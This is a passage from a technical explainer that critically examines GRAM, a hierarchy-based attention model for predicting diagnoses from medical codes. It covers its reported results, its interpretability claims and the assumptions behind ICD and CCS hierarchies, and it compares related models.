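In this invented example, two sibling codes have opposite basic embeddings, (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Their parent has (0, 1) and the top category has (1, 1), and there is no root. Both codes have scores of 0 for themselves, 1 for the parent and 2 for the top category, which give weights of 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. The final embeddings are

$$0.090\,(1,0)+0.245\,(0,1)+0.665\,(1,1) = (0.755,\ 0.910)$$

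$$0.090\,(-1,0)+0.245\,(0,1)+0.665\,(1,1) = (0.575,\ 0.910)$$

Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. It is −1 for the two codes' basic embeddings and 0.99 for their final ones, so the recurrent network receives almost the same input for both codes. This is useful if the codes are rare variants of one disease, but it is a problem if one is dangerous and the other harmless, because the model can hardly distinguish them.

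Reversing the scores gives each code a weight of 0.665 for itself and 0.090 for the top category. The final embeddings become (0.755, 0.335) and (−0.575, 0.335), with a cosine similarity of −0.59. GRAM can therefore give two codes similar embeddings or very different ones, depending on the scores.

### Starting from co-occurrence counts

Choi and colleagues also tested GRAM+, which differs from GRAM only in the starting values of its basic embeddings. Before the main training, GRAM+ fits these embeddings to counts of how often codes and categories occur together in a visit. For these counts, each visit also includes the ancestors of its codes, with each ancestor counted once for every code in the visit that falls under it.

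Broad categories get large counts because each code in a visit adds one to every category above it. In a visit with codes for hypertension, dysrhythmia and valve disease, all three belong to diseases of the circulatory system, so that category counts three times. Dysrhythmia and valve disease also belong to diseases of the heart, which counts twice. The co-occurrence of two items is the product of their counts, so it is 1 × 3 = 3 for the hypertension code and the circulatory category, and 2 × 3 = 6 for the heart and circulatory categories.

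GRAM+ adds up these products over all visits and fits the embeddings with GloVe, a method that researchers developed for words. GloVe minimizes

$$J=\sum_{i,j} f(M_{ij})\left(\mathbf{e}_i^\top\mathbf{e}_j+b_i+b_j-\log M_{ij}\right)^2$$

where $M_{ij}$ is the total for items $i$ and $j$, and $b_i$ and $b_j$ are constants that training also adjusts. The function $f$ is 1 for totals of 100 or more and $(M_{ij}/100)^{0.75}$ below that, so a pair with a total of 10 has a weight of only 0.18. The main training then continues from these embeddings.

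### What the weights explain

GRAM's attention weights don't depend on the patient. The weights for code 401.9 (hypertension) are the same for a 50-year-old with two visits and an 80-year-old with ninety. After training, a developer can therefore compute the final embedding of every code once, store the results in a table, and delete the hierarchy and the scoring network without changing any predictions. Because the weights show only how GRAM built each code's embedding, explaining why one patient's predicted risk is high would take an attribution method such as integrated gradients, as it would for any other recurrent network.

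In *KAME*, Ma, You and colleagues (2018) made the related criticism that the hierarchy affects GRAM's predictions only indirectly. They built a model whose weights for ancestors, unlike GRAM's, vary between patients.

GRAM's embeddings could also be used in RETAIN, whose formula requires only that a visit's embedding be the sum of its codes' embeddings. Each code's contribution would then split into one part for the code itself and one for each ancestor. A doctor could see, for example, that most of a rare heart code's contribution came from what the model had learned about heart disease in general.

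### Predicting the next visit's diagnoses

Choi and colleagues compared GRAM and GRAM+ with five other models. One is GRAM with a false hierarchy, in which each code has five ancestors drawn at random from CCS. The other four are recurrent networks without attention:

- a plain network with detailed codes
- the same network with embeddings that start from co-occurrence counts of the codes alone
- a network in which the parent category replaces every code (simple grouping)
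- a network in which the parent category replaces only the rare codes

All the models had a similar number of parameters, so GRAM's results are not due to a larger network. The two tables below show how often a model's top guesses included a true diagnosis. The rows run from the rarest fifth of the diagnosis groups to the most common fifth.

| Sutter data, top 5 guesses | GRAM+ | GRAM | GRAM, random ancestors | Plain network | Plain network, co-occurrence start | Simple grouping | Grouping of rare codes only |
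|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 0.0150 | 0.0042 | 0.0050 | 0.0080 | 0.0069 | 0.0085 | 0.0062 |
| 20–40 | 0.3242 | 0.2987 | 0.2700 | 0.2691 | 0.2742 | 0.3078 | 0.2768 |
| 40–60 | 0.4325 | 0.4224 | 0.4010 | 0.4134 | 0.4140 | 0.4369 | 0.4176 |
| 60–80 | 0.4238 | 0.4193 | 0.4059 | 0.4227 | 0.4212 | 0.4330 | 0.4226 |
| 80–100 | 0.4903 | 0.4895 | 0.4853 | 0.4951 | 0.4959 | 0.4924 | 0.4956 |

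| MIMIC-III, top 20 guesses | GRAM+ | GRAM | GRAM, random ancestors | Plain network | Plain network, co-occurrence start | Simple grouping | Grouping of rare codes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 0.0672 | 0.0556 | 0.0329 | 0.0454 | 0.0454 | 0.0578 | 0.0454 |
| 20–40 | 0.1787 | 0.1016 | 0.0708 | 0.0731 | 0.0843 | 0.1328 | 0.0653 |
| 40–60 | 0.2644 | 0.1935 | 0.1346 | 0.1804 | 0.2080 | 0.2455 | 0.1843 |
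| 60–80 | 0.2490 | 0.2296 | 0.1512 | 0.2371 | 0.2494 | 0.2667 | 0.2364 |
| 80–100 | 0.6267 | 0.6363 | 0.4494 | 0.6243 | 0.6239 | 0.6387 | 0.6277 |

According to the paper's abstract, GRAM was 10% more accurate for rarely observed diseases. This figure comes from the 20–40 band of MIMIC-III, where GRAM+ reached 0.1787 and the plain network 0.0731. The gain is 10.6 percentage points, so GRAM+ found more than twice as many of these diagnoses. Simple grouping reached 0.1328, achieving more than half of the gain without attention weights.

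Simple grouping also beat GRAM+ in the three most common bands of the Sutter data and the two most common bands of MIMIC-III, and it beat GRAM without the co-occurrence start in all ten bands. On this task, the attention mechanism alone did not justify its extra complexity, and much of GRAM+'s success came from its starting values. Choi and colleagues did not test simple grouping with a co-occurrence start, which would have shown whether the attention weights add anything to the two simpler methods.

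The task probably favors grouping the input codes, because the targets are also CCS groups. A model that only has to predict "hypertension" loses little accuracy if its inputs don't distinguish 401.1 from 401.9.

On the Sutter data, every model missed nearly all of the rarest diagnoses. GRAM+ did best, finding 1.5% of them, and GRAM without co-occurrence initialization did worst, finding 0.4%. GRAM's design may partly explain this. It uses the hierarchy only for its input embeddings, while the final layer has separate weights for each diagnosis group and has to learn them from that group's own cases. Better embeddings of patients' earlier codes can only partly make up for having few patients with a diagnosis in the training data.

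### What the random ancestors show

The model with random ancestors was not initialized from co-occurrence data, so it should be compared with GRAM rather than GRAM+. In the 20–40 band of MIMIC-III, GRAM reached 0.1016 with the true ancestors and 0.0708 with random ones. The two models are otherwise built alike, so unless the difference is due to chance, it must come from the correct links.

Random ancestors hurt GRAM's performance most when data were scarce. For the most common diagnoses in MIMIC-III, GRAM with random ancestors scored 0.4494, while the plain network scored 0.6243. The model could have learned to ignore the random ancestors by giving nearly all the attention weight to each code itself, but with only 7,499 patients it evidently did not. On the much larger Sutter dataset, the drop for the most common diagnoses was only about 0.01. The quality of the hierarchy therefore matters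 most to developers with little data.

However, outperforming random ancestors shows only that the CCS hierarchy is better than a random one, not that its finer arrangement matters. Choi and colleagues also tried the ICD-9 hierarchy and got similar results.

GRAM's published software renumbers every medical code when it builds the hierarchy. If a programming error leaves the patients' records with numbers that don't match, a code will receive some other code's ancestors. Choi and colleagues credit Tian Bai, a doctoral student at Temple University, with finding a problem in this renumbering, which they have since fixed. Anyone who adapts the software can check for such errors by looking up the ancestors of a few familiar codes.

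The instructions can mislead users in two other ways. The program already shifts the targets by one visit, so a user who also shifts them would train the model to predict the visit after next. The quick-start example predicts three-digit ICD-9 codes instead of the paper's CCS groups, so its accuracy is not comparable with the results in the tables above.

### Predicting heart failure with less data

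To predict heart failure, Choi and colleagues used the records of 30,727 Sutter patients, 3,408 of whom developed the disease. They trained each model on ten amounts of data, from 10% of the training set (about 2,300 patients) to all of it (about 23,000).

| AUC, by share of training data | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM+ | 0.7970 | 0.8223 | 0.8307 | 0.8389 | 0.8448 |
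| GRAM | 0.7981 | 0.8217 | 0.8340 | 0.8372 | 0.8447 |
| GRAM, random ancestors | 0.7644 | 0.7882 | 0.7986 | 0.8143 | 0.8226 |
| Plain network, co-occurrence start | 0.7930 | 0.8117 | 0.8162 | 0.8261 | 0.8335 |
| Plain network | 0.7811 | 0.7942 | 0.8066 | 0.8156 | 0.8314 |
| Simple grouping | 0.7799 | 0.8022 | 0.8108 | 0.8177 | 0.8258 |
| Grouping of rare codes only | 0.7830 | 0.8067 | 0.8064 | 0.8211 | 0.8291 |

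The table doesn't support the abstract's claim that GRAM improved the AUC by 3% "using an order of magnitude less training data". With a tenth of the data, GRAM scored 0.7981, which is 0.033 below the 0.8314 that the plain network scored with all the data. GRAM first overtook that score with 30% of the data, which is still a useful result. The table shows a gain of nearly 0.03 only when both models had the same 20% or 30% of the data.

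This is also the task where GRAM clearly beat simple grouping, by 0.019 with all the data. Grouping helped the plain network with 20% to 50% of the data but hurt it from 70% upward, presumably because the network then had enough data to learn from the detailed codes. GRAM kept the detailed codes and did better than the plain network, with or without grouping, at every data size.

The results are less favorable to GRAM with 10% of the data, where a hierarchy should help most. GRAM gained 0.017 over the plain network, but the plain network with a co-occurrence start gained 0.012 without a hierarchy. The co-occurrence start made almost no difference to GRAM on this task. Choi and colleagues suggest that it helps more with predicting the next visit because that task is also about which diagnoses occur together.

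The GRAM paper reports no margins of error. In the RETAIN study, which had a test set of about the same size, the standard deviations were around 0.01, so GRAM's lead of 0.013 over the plain network when trained on all the data is not decisive. GRAM's lead at all ten training-set sizes is more convincing, although the models were presumably tested on the same patients each time.

GRAM took longer to train than the plain network. On the Sutter diagnosis task, it needed 39 passes through the data at 525 seconds each, or about 5.7 hours, compared with 2.3 hours for the plain network. Predictions take no longer, because the table of final embeddings has already been computed by then.

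### A test by another group

In *KAME*, Ma and colleagues tested GRAM and their own earlier model, Dipole, on three datasets. The table gives the share of all true diagnosis categories that were among each model's top five guesses.

| Dataset | Patients | GRAM | Dipole | Plain network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicaid | 99,159 | 0.5279 | 0.5406 | 0.4914 |
| Medicaid, diabetes only | 17,584 | 0.4958 | 0.5110 | 0.4984 |
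| MIMIC-III | 7,499 | 0.3123 | 0.2774 | 0.2941 |

On MIMIC-III, which has few patients with few visits each, GRAM did best and Dipole did worse than the plain network. On both Medicaid datasets, Dipole beat GRAM without using a hierarchy as input. Ma and colleagues conclude that a model with enough data can learn good embeddings from the records alone. The differences on the Medicaid data are small, though, and GRAM was slightly ahead with 20 guesses. Ma and colleagues don't mention initializing GRAM's embeddings from code co-occurrence, so they may have tested the weaker version of GRAM.

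### Four diseases and their weights

To show that GRAM's attention makes sense, Choi and colleagues charted the weights of four codes in the heart failure model:

| Code | Frequency | Siblings | Largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other pneumothorax (512.89) | Rare | 5 | Top category |
| Temporomandibular joint disorder (524.63) | Rare | 139 | Parent |
| Unspecified essential hypertension (401.9) | Very common | 2 | The code itself |
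| Flu vaccination (V04.81) | Common | 103 | Parent |

According to the GRAM paper, the model uses the most specific level of the hierarchy that has enough data. Hypertension is common enough to have its own embedding. A rare jaw disorder has few examples of its own, but its parent category has 140 codes below it and so plenty of examples. A collapsed lung is also rare and has few sibling codes, so GRAM has to use the top category.

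This is plausible, but flu vaccination doesn't fit it very well, because the code is common and yet its parent has the larger weight. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the code's many siblings. Another possible reason is that the type of vaccine does little to predict heart failure, so separating this code from its siblings would hardly have improved the model's predictions. Hypertension is a major cause of heart failure, so its large weight on itself could reflect its importance for the task as well as its frequency.

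Four examples aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. A chart of each code's weight for itself against its frequency, covering all 5,689 codes in the heart failure model, would have been much stronger evidence. Choi and colleagues also trained the same model on a tenth of the data. If scarcity drives the weights, most codes in that version should have had more weight on their ancestors.

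A more basic problem is that different weights can produce the same embedding. In the example with two siblings, the final embeddings were (0.755, 0.910) and (0.575, 0.910), and the top category had the largest weight. If the two codes instead had basic embeddings of (1.01, 0.82) and (0.65, 0.82), with both ancestors unchanged, and the weights were 0.5 for the code and 0.25 for each ancestor, the final embeddings and every prediction would be exactly the same. But a chart of the weights would now suggest that GRAM relies mainly on the codes themselves. As with RETAIN's visit weights, two equally accurate models could lead readers to different explanations.

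### What the plots of embeddings prove

Choi and colleagues also judged GRAM's embeddings by how well they match the hierarchy. They used t-SNE, which arranges points in two dimensions so that close neighbors stay close, to plot the final embeddings of 2,000 random diagnosis codes from the Sutter data. They colored each point by its top-level CCS category. The colors form clear clusters for GRAM and GRAM+ but are much more mixed for the other models. They concluded that GRAM's embeddings are interpretable and that such embeddings are necessary for accurate predictions when data are scarce. Ma and colleagues later made similar plots for *KAME* and also took the clusters as a sign of interpretability.

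But GRAM builds its embeddings from the same hierarchy that determines the colors. Codes in the same category share ancestors, so they share parts of their embeddings even before training. If each code has three ancestors, all basic embeddings are random vectors of equal length, and all four weights are equal, then two siblings share three of their four parts and have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. The similarity is about 0.25 for two codes that share only the top category, and about 0 for codes from different categories. An untrained GRAM would therefore produce clusters that match the colors. The plots show that training did not destroy this structure, but they are not evidence that GRAM learned anything about diseases.

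The plot for random ancestors doesn't solve this problem. It has no clear clusters, but its points are colored by the true categories, which the model with random ancestors never received.

The paper's own results also contradict the claim that such embeddings are necessary. Choi and colleagues considered the plots for GRAM and GRAM+ quite similar, but GRAM+ identified more than three times as many of the rarest diagnoses in the Sutter data as GRAM did. The plain network, whose plot was jumbled, identified nearly twice as many as GRAM.

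A t-SNE plot is also a poor measure of how distinct the clusters are. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that strongly and very weakly separated data can produce exactly the same plot, because adding a constant to all the squared distances between points leaves the plot unchanged. For example, if the squared distance is 1 within clusters and 4 between them, points in different clusters are twice as far apart as points in the same cluster. Adding 100 makes the squared distances 101 and 104, so the distances differ by only 1.5%, but the plot is the same. Adding a constant doesn't change the order of each point's neighbors, so a plot can still be a rough guide to which codes are close.

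Computing similarities from the embeddings themselves avoids this distortion, but not the circularity. In *Hierarchical Modeling of ICD Codes in EHR Foundation Models*, Thukral, Kang and colleagues (2026) added a hierarchy to another model and found that the average similarity of closely related codes rose from 0.286 to 0.357. They take this as a sign of better clinical organization, but the similarity of more distantly related codes in the same chapter rose slightly more, from 0.267 to 0.344.

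Agreement between a model's embeddings and a hierarchy is more informative when the model was not given the hierarchy. *Transfer Learning in Electronic Health Records through Clinical Concept Embedding* (2021) reports that BEHRT's embeddings formed clusters that agreed with the ICD-10 hierarchy. BEHRT learns from the order of diagnoses in patients' records, so this agreement had to come from the data. It may not be purely medical, because an expert who reviewed the nearest neighbors of some diseases found both meaningful associations and patterns that seemed to come from how the health system records diseases.

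A better test for a model that does use a hierarchy is whether its embeddings capture medical relationships that the hierarchy leaves out. *KEEP* (Elhussein, Meddeb and colleagues, 2025) combined a hierarchy with co-occurrence counts and tested the resulting embeddings on known complications and comorbidities (diseases that often occur together), as well as on the hierarchy's own links. A disease and its complication often belong to different body systems, so shared ancestors alone would not give them similar embeddings.

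## Checking whether the hierarchy's assumptions hold

GRAM builds each code's embedding as a weighted average of the code and its ancestors. This can help only as far as five assumptions hold:

1. Codes under the same parent carry similar risk.
2. A model learns broader categories more reliably than single codes.
3. "Is a kind of" is the relation between diseases that matters most.
4. One hierarchy suits every prediction task.
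5. The classification places diseases together because they are clinically alike, not because it is convenient for administrators.

Choi and colleagues state the first two assumptions explicitly. They expect neighboring codes to have similar patients, and they put more weight on the ancestors of rare codes because a model can learn the ancestors "more accurately". They assume the other three implicitly by using the parent-child links of CCS for every task.

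### Siblings with different risks

Sibling codes usually share an organ or a cause, and often a treatment and a type of doctor. Some of the best evidence that this similarity helps with rare codes comes from drugs. In *SMI*, the embedding of a drug is a sum of language-model embeddings over the five levels of a drug classification. For 98 drugs that occurred only 10 to 20 times, a version with tuned level weights had a Recall@15 of 44.2%, compared with 37.6% for the same language model without the hierarchy. However, GRAM, which also uses a hierarchy, reached only 34.5%, the lowest of all the models tested.

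Diabetes is the standard counterexample. Cheong, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Integration of Categorical and Multi-relational Ontologies with EHR Data*, point out that type 1 (250.01) and type 2 (250.00) share the CCS category "Diabetes mellitus without complication", although a patient should have only one. They write both that the two codes never occur together and that they rarely do. The second claim is more realistic, since coders sometimes record the wrong type.

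But two codes can have similar consequences even if they rarely occur together. Few patients break both wrists, for example, but breaking the left one has much the same long-term effects as breaking the right. A better reason for a model that predicts heart failure to separate the two types of diabetes is that they affect different people and need different treatment. Type 1 often starts in childhood and requires insulin from the beginning, while type 2 usually starts in adulthood and often accompanies obesity and high blood pressure.

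Siblings can differ even more in ICD-10-CM, where the last character of an injury code gives the type of encounter. S72.001A is the first treatment of a broken hip, when the patient is probably about to have surgery, and S72.001D is a routine follow-up while the same fracture heals.

Diseases in a broad category are less alike than those in a narrow one. Thukral and colleagues measured the average similarity of embeddings within each ICD-10 chapter. For the 5,937 codes in the injury chapter, it was only 0.05 without a hierarchy and 0.10 with one. They count this as a 100% improvement and suggest that a hierarchy helps slightly more in such diverse chapters. The result could equally mean that the chapter provides little information about any one injury.

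Cheong and colleagues' model can give a category up to three embeddings. On MIMIC-III, it used an average of 2.75 embeddings per category for the 20 broadest categories and 1.44 for the 209 narrowest. This fits the idea that broad categories are mixed, but the model's rule for adding embeddings exaggerates the pattern. It adds one whenever any single code gives the category an attention weight above 0.8, so a category with more codes has more chances to gain an embedding.

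### When the parent is the better guide

The argument for using broader categories is that they occur more often, so their embeddings should have less error. *SMI* assumes that the error in a code's embedding has variance $\sigma^2/n$, where $n$ is the number of times the code occurs. Under this assumption, the error variance for a code that occurs 4 times is 100 times that for a category that occurs 400 times.

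A reliable risk estimate for a parent category can still be wrong for a code under it. Suppose 1,000 patients have some code under the parent and 10% of them develop the outcome, while ten other patients have a rare code under the same parent. If the true risk for the rare code is 12%, the rate among its ten patients will typically be off by about 10 percentage points, while the parent's rate is off by only 2. If the true risk is 40%, the ten patients give the better estimate, typically off by about 15 points compared with 30 for the parent's rate.

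*SMI* rules out a systematic error of this kind by assumption. It treats the meaning of a child code as the meaning of its parent plus an offset, and it assumes that these offsets average zero and are independent of one another. It then proves that summing over the hierarchy makes codes easier to distinguish, provided the true distance between them stays fixed. For two siblings $c$ and $d$, though, the shared ancestors cancel in the basic version, which weights all levels equally:

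$$\mathbf{e}_c^{\text{SMI}} - \mathbf{e}_d^{\text{SMI}} = \mathbf{e}_c - \mathbf{e}_d$$

The hierarchy leaves the difference between the siblings unchanged, including the noise. The method can help a model tell a rare kidney disease from a skin disease, but not from another rare kidney disease.

The paper tests its assumption on pairs such as "diabetes mellitus" and "diabetes mellitus with renal manifestations". Offsets between paired codes had an average cosine similarity of 0.655 when the pairs added the same phrase, compared with 0.080 when they added different phrases. This is weak support because the embeddings came from the wording of the codes, so a shared phrase would produce similar offsets whatever happened to the patients. The proof also requires the offsets to be independent, and offsets that resemble each other are not. The test left out codes with words such as "other" and "unspecified",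 for which the assumption is most doubtful.

### Relations that a tree leaves out

"Is a kind of" is a sensible relation for averaging embeddings. If the training data includes few cases of a rare form of pneumonia, the embedding for pneumonia in general is a reasonable substitute. Other relations don't provide such a substitute. Diabetes can cause blindness, for example, but an average of their embeddings would describe neither condition.

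However, the levels of ICD often don't express this relation. According to *The rendering of human phenotype and rare diseases in ICD-11*, the links in a classification are rarely formal "is a" statements and usually mean only that one category is broader than another.

A tree also separates medically related diseases. ICD-9 lists diabetes in the endocrine chapter, diabetic retinopathy (362.01) and diabetic nerve damage (357.2) in the chapter for the nervous system and sense organs, and diabetic kidney disease (583.81) in the genitourinary chapter. ICD-10 partly remedies this by using a dagger and an asterisk to link the code for a cause to the code for its effect. But Harrison, Weber and colleagues (2021) report in *ICD-11* that record systems often fail to capture such links or lose them in processing.

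Zhang, Lv and colleagues, in *SHARK*, call ICD a rigid taxonomy, because two codes that separate near the top of the tree can never meet again lower down. They give several examples:

| Related conditions | Where ICD places them |
|---|---|
| Essential hypertension (I10) and hyperlipidemia (E78.5) | Circulatory; endocrine and metabolic |
| Infection with respiratory syncytial virus (079.6) and bronchiolitis from the same virus (466.11) | Infectious; respiratory |
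| Injury to the duodenum (863.21) and inflammation of the duodenum with bleeding (535.61) | Injury; digestive |

The virus is the most convincing example, since one code names the infection and the other names an illness it causes. Hypertension and hyperlipidemia are so common that a model can learn their connection from the records alone. The third pair involves the same organ, but a patient whose duodenum was torn in a car crash has a very different outlook from one whose duodenum is inflamed.

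A missing link in the hierarchy does less harm than a wrong one. If diabetes and retinopathy aren't linked, GRAM can still learn the relation from patients who have both codes. But if a rare code has an unsuitable parent, GRAM may rely on that parent because the data contain few examples of the code.

### Different tasks, different neighbors

There is some evidence that one hierarchy can serve several tasks. Choi and colleagues got similar results with the ICD-9 hierarchy and with CCS. Thukral and colleagues tested all seven combinations of three ICD-10 hierarchy levels in a transformer and in a model based on a graph of diagnoses. The models predicted readmission within 30 days and whether the next admission would be an emergency. Adding the hierarchy improved the AUC significantly in 26 of 28 comparisons. Most gains were around 0.01, and the largest was from 0.7682 to 0.7941.

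Thukral and colleagues conclude that the best level depends on the task, but their transformer results give little support for this. The narrowest level alone was best for emergency admissions, and for readmission it scored almost the same as all three levels together (0.6921 against 0.6923).

Changing the hospitals made a larger difference. Thukral and colleagues replaced only the final classifier of the trained models, then tested them on intensive care patients from a dataset covering more than 200 hospitals. Six of the seven combinations still helped the graph model, but only one helped the transformer.

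Medicine gives clearer reasons to doubt that one hierarchy is enough. The two types of diabetes differ in how they relate to heart failure, but both damage the retina over time, so a model that predicts eye disease could reasonably treat them as similar.

In another example, ICD-10 divides heart attacks by the part of the heart affected, while ICD-11 divides them by whether the electrocardiogram shows ST elevation, a pattern that often means a blocked artery needs reopening at once. For predicting emergency procedures, sibling codes in ICD-11 are probably more alike than those in ICD-10. Harrison and colleagues expect the best arrangement to vary with its use, for example in dermatology, primary care or public health.

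### What ICD was designed for

ICD places many codes according to medical knowledge. ICD-11, for example, splits a former chapter into one for blood diseases and one for immune diseases because the two groups differ in causes, symptoms and care.

But ICD is primarily a tool for counting. *Rare diseases in ICD11* explains that ICD-10 gives each disease only one place so that it isn't counted twice. If a disease affects several body systems, one system takes priority, and notes in the other chapters direct coders to that system's chapter. SNOMED CT doesn't need this rule because it allows a concept to have several parents.

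Stroke starts in the blood vessels and damages the brain. ICD-10 places it with circulatory diseases and ICD-11 with neurological ones, so GRAM would give it different ancestors under the two versions. The classification also has to assign a chapter to categories that fit none, such as sarcoidosis, which causes inflammation in several organs. ICD-10 places it with blood and immune disorders, but *Enriching a primary health care version of ICD-10 using SNOMED CT mapping* notes that SNOMED CT classifies it as a multisystem disorder.

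The rules for creating categories are a particular problem for rare diseases. According to the NHS Data Dictionary's *International Classification of Diseases (ICD-10)*, a disease gets its own category if it is frequent or especially important for public health. Otherwise, ICD-10 puts it in a group of "separate but related conditions". The rare codes that GRAM is meant to help are therefore the most likely to have a parent category that mixes different conditions.

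### "Other" and "unspecified"

A statistical classification also needs a place for every case, so ICD has categories for cases that fit nowhere else. Harrison and colleagues say these categories have meaning only within a particular classification, and the database of medical concepts behind ICD-11 leaves them out.

*Pediatric Clinical Classification System for use in Canadian inpatient settings* lists the contents of one such category, "Other skin disorders". Of the category's 2,315 hospital encounters, 27.2% were for scars, 25.1% were for one type of cyst, and the rest included several other cysts and unspecified skin disorders. A child with a burn scar and a child with a cyst have little in common except that neither fits a more specific category.

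The diseases covered by a "not elsewhere classified" code also change over time. SNOMED International, which maintains SNOMED CT, warns that each new specific code narrows the meaning of that phrase. A model trained on old records may therefore associate the "not elsewhere classified" code with diseases that have since received their own codes.

"Unspecified" codes have a different defect. *Development of the International Classification of Diseases Ontology (ICDO)* discusses N19, unspecified kidney failure, which ICD-10 places beside specific types of kidney failure. Nothing distinguishes N19 from these types, so it is closer in meaning to their parent. The same is true of 401.9, unspecified essential hypertension. Patients with this code may have any form of the disease, and the code may mainly indicate that the doctor had little time or information. In the embeddings of Cheong and colleagues,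 unspecified viral pneumonia (480.9) lay at a distance from two specific viral pneumonias, even though all three share a category.

### Comparing outcome rates among siblings

A developer can test the first assumption before training anything, by comparing how often patients with each sibling code develop the outcome. In this invented example, two categories each contain two common codes and one rare code:

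| Category | Code | Patients | Developed the outcome | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | A | 1,000 | 78 | 7.8% |
| Uniform | B | 500 | 42 | 8.4% |
| Uniform | C | 20 | 3 | 15% |
| Mixed | D | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| Mixed | E | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| Mixed | F | 20 | 3 | 15% |

The common codes have a combined rate of 8% (120 of 1,500) in both categories. A and B differ by 0.6 percentage points, well within the standard error of about 1.5 points. D and E differ by 18 points, which can't plausibly be chance.

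The rare codes C and F each have three cases in 20 patients, but the best predictions for them differ. In a sample this small, an observed rate of 15% is compatible with a true rate of 8%, so it makes sense to rely on C's parent. For F, 8% is a poor guess because neither common sibling has a rate near it. F's data are about 32 times as likely if F resembles E as if it resembles D, so a model that took F's embedding mostly from the parent would probably underestimate the risk.

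Such errors are easy to miss because they can cancel out. If a model predicted 8% for every patient with D or E, its predictions would add up to 80 cases among the D patients, where there were 20, and 40 among the E patients, where there were 100. The predicted total would match the actual total of 120, so a developer who checked only whole categories would miss the errors.

The comparison needs some care:

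- Use only the training data, so that the choice of hierarchy doesn't depend on the test patients.
- Compare patients of similar age. Type 1 diabetes may appear safer than type 2 only because the patients are younger.
- Expect some false alarms. With 500 uniform categories, a test at the usual 5% level would still flag about 25 of them.
- Repeat the comparison for each outcome, since siblings can be alike for one and different for another.

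Rare codes have too few patients to be tested individually, but a developer can pool them. If the parent codes are informative, rare codes whose frequent siblings have high outcome rates should together have a higher outcome rate than rare codes whose frequent siblings have low outcome rates.

Outcome rates only roughly predict what GRAM will do, because it learns embeddings, not rates. If GRAM represents D and E mostly with their own embeddings, their parent's embedding can fit F and other rare codes. Finding out whether a mixed category does harm requires training the model.

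### Random hierarchies and simple grouping

The next check is to train the same model with a false hierarchy. Choi and colleagues did this by giving each code five random ancestors, which may also have changed how many ancestors a code had. A stricter control shuffles the codes among the existing categories, so that only the members of each category change and not its size. Shuffling codes only within their chapter would show whether the levels below the chapter matter. Each version needs several runs, because a single shuffle may perform well by chance.

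*SHARK* shows why this control is useful. It gives each diagnosis four labels derived from clusters of language-model embeddings, and Zhang and colleagues also trained a version with random labels. On MIMIC-III, true diagnoses were among the top 20 predictions 53.94% of the time with the real labels and 51.43% with random ones. The random version beat KAME, which uses a real medical hierarchy, on all four measures on MIMIC-III but lost to it on three of the four on MIMIC-IV. Much of *SHARK*'s lead over KAME on MIMIC-III therefore came from parts of the model other than the real labels.

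Thukral and colleagues did not test a random hierarchy, so their 26 improvements could partly come from the extra embeddings and graph links. Their transformer used the first one, two or three characters of each code instead of the official ICD levels. For example, H covers diseases of both the eye and the ear, and D covers some tumors as well as blood diseases. Adding the first letter alone still improved the transformer's AUC on both tasks, which makes a comparison with a random hierarchy even more desirable.

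The developer should also compare the model with simple grouping, preferably at more than one level of the hierarchy. Simple grouping beat the version of GRAM without co-occurrence initialization throughout the next-visit task. If grouping at any level does as well as the full model, the attention weights add nothing, even if the hierarchy itself is useful.

### Results by code frequency

An overall AUC is a poor measure of how well a model handles rare codes because each one appears in few patients' records. Choi and colleagues grouped their next-visit results by the frequency of the target diagnoses, but GRAM's hierarchy changes the embeddings of the input codes. A more direct test would compare the models' errors on patients with at least one rare code in their history.

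Those patients should then be divided again by whether their rare codes belong to uniform or mixed categories, with "other" and "unspecified" codes reported separately. If the hierarchy improves predictions for codes like C and worsens them for codes like F, the two effects can cancel out in the average for all rare codes, and the hierarchy would then appear to make no difference.

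## Choosing another hierarchy or none

If these checks reveal many mixed categories, a developer can use the hierarchy differently, replace it or do without one. Researchers have tried all three options since GRAM, usually by dropping one of its assumptions.

### Adding ICD-10 levels to a model

GRAM's attention weights add up to one, so giving a code's ancestors more weight leaves less for the code's own embedding. This makes sense only if the ancestors' embeddings are more reliable. In their June 2026 study of ICD-10, Thukral and colleagues avoided that assumption in their transformer by adding the ancestors' embeddings to the code's own, which keeps its full weight. They also switched each of three levels on and off, which tests whether the same levels suit both of their tasks.

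The transformer extends BEHRT with up to three extra embeddings per diagnosis. For S72.001A, the first treatment of a broken hip, it adds one embedding shared by all codes that begin with S, one for S7 and one for S72. A follow-up visit for the same fracture (S72.001D) gets the same three embeddings, so the two codes start with partly similar representations, but training can still separate them.

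The second model arranges the diagnoses in a graph. It links two diagnoses that occur in the same visit more often than chance would predict, as measured by pointwise mutual information (PMI):

$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

If two codes each appear in 10% of visits, they would appear together in 1% of visits by chance. If they actually appear together in 4%, their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log 4, or about 1.39. Further links connect each diagnosis to its ICD-10 chapter, its block and a group of codes with the same first two characters. A graph network learns embeddings from all these links by mixing each item's embedding with those of its neighbors. A transformer then starts from these embeddings to predict outcomes.

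In the table, the broad, middle and narrow levels for the transformer are the first one, two and three characters of a code. For the graph model, they are the chapter, block and two-character group. The two-character group is not always narrower than the block. For example, heart attacks (I21) and pulmonary embolism (I26) belong to different blocks but share the group I2.

| Levels added (AUC) | Readmission, transformer | Readmission, graph | Emergency, transformer | Emergency, graph |
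|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6808 | 0.6992 | 0.7682 | 0.7495 |
| Broad | 0.6858 | 0.7086 | 0.7848 | 0.7538 |
| Middle | 0.6811 | 0.7079 | 0.7698 | 0.7555 |
| Narrow | 0.6921 | 0.7086 | 0.7941 | 0.7556 |
| Broad and middle | 0.6863 | 0.7105 | 0.7838 | 0.7557 |
| Broad and narrow | 0.6918 | 0.7097 | 0.7924 | 0.7557 |
| Middle and narrow | 0.6917 | 0.7113 | 0.7903 | 0.7577 |
| All three | 0.6923 | 0.7114 | 0.7917 | 0.7567 |

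The two comparisons out of 28 without a significant gain both involved the transformer's middle level on its own, once for each task.

### What a gain of 0.01 means

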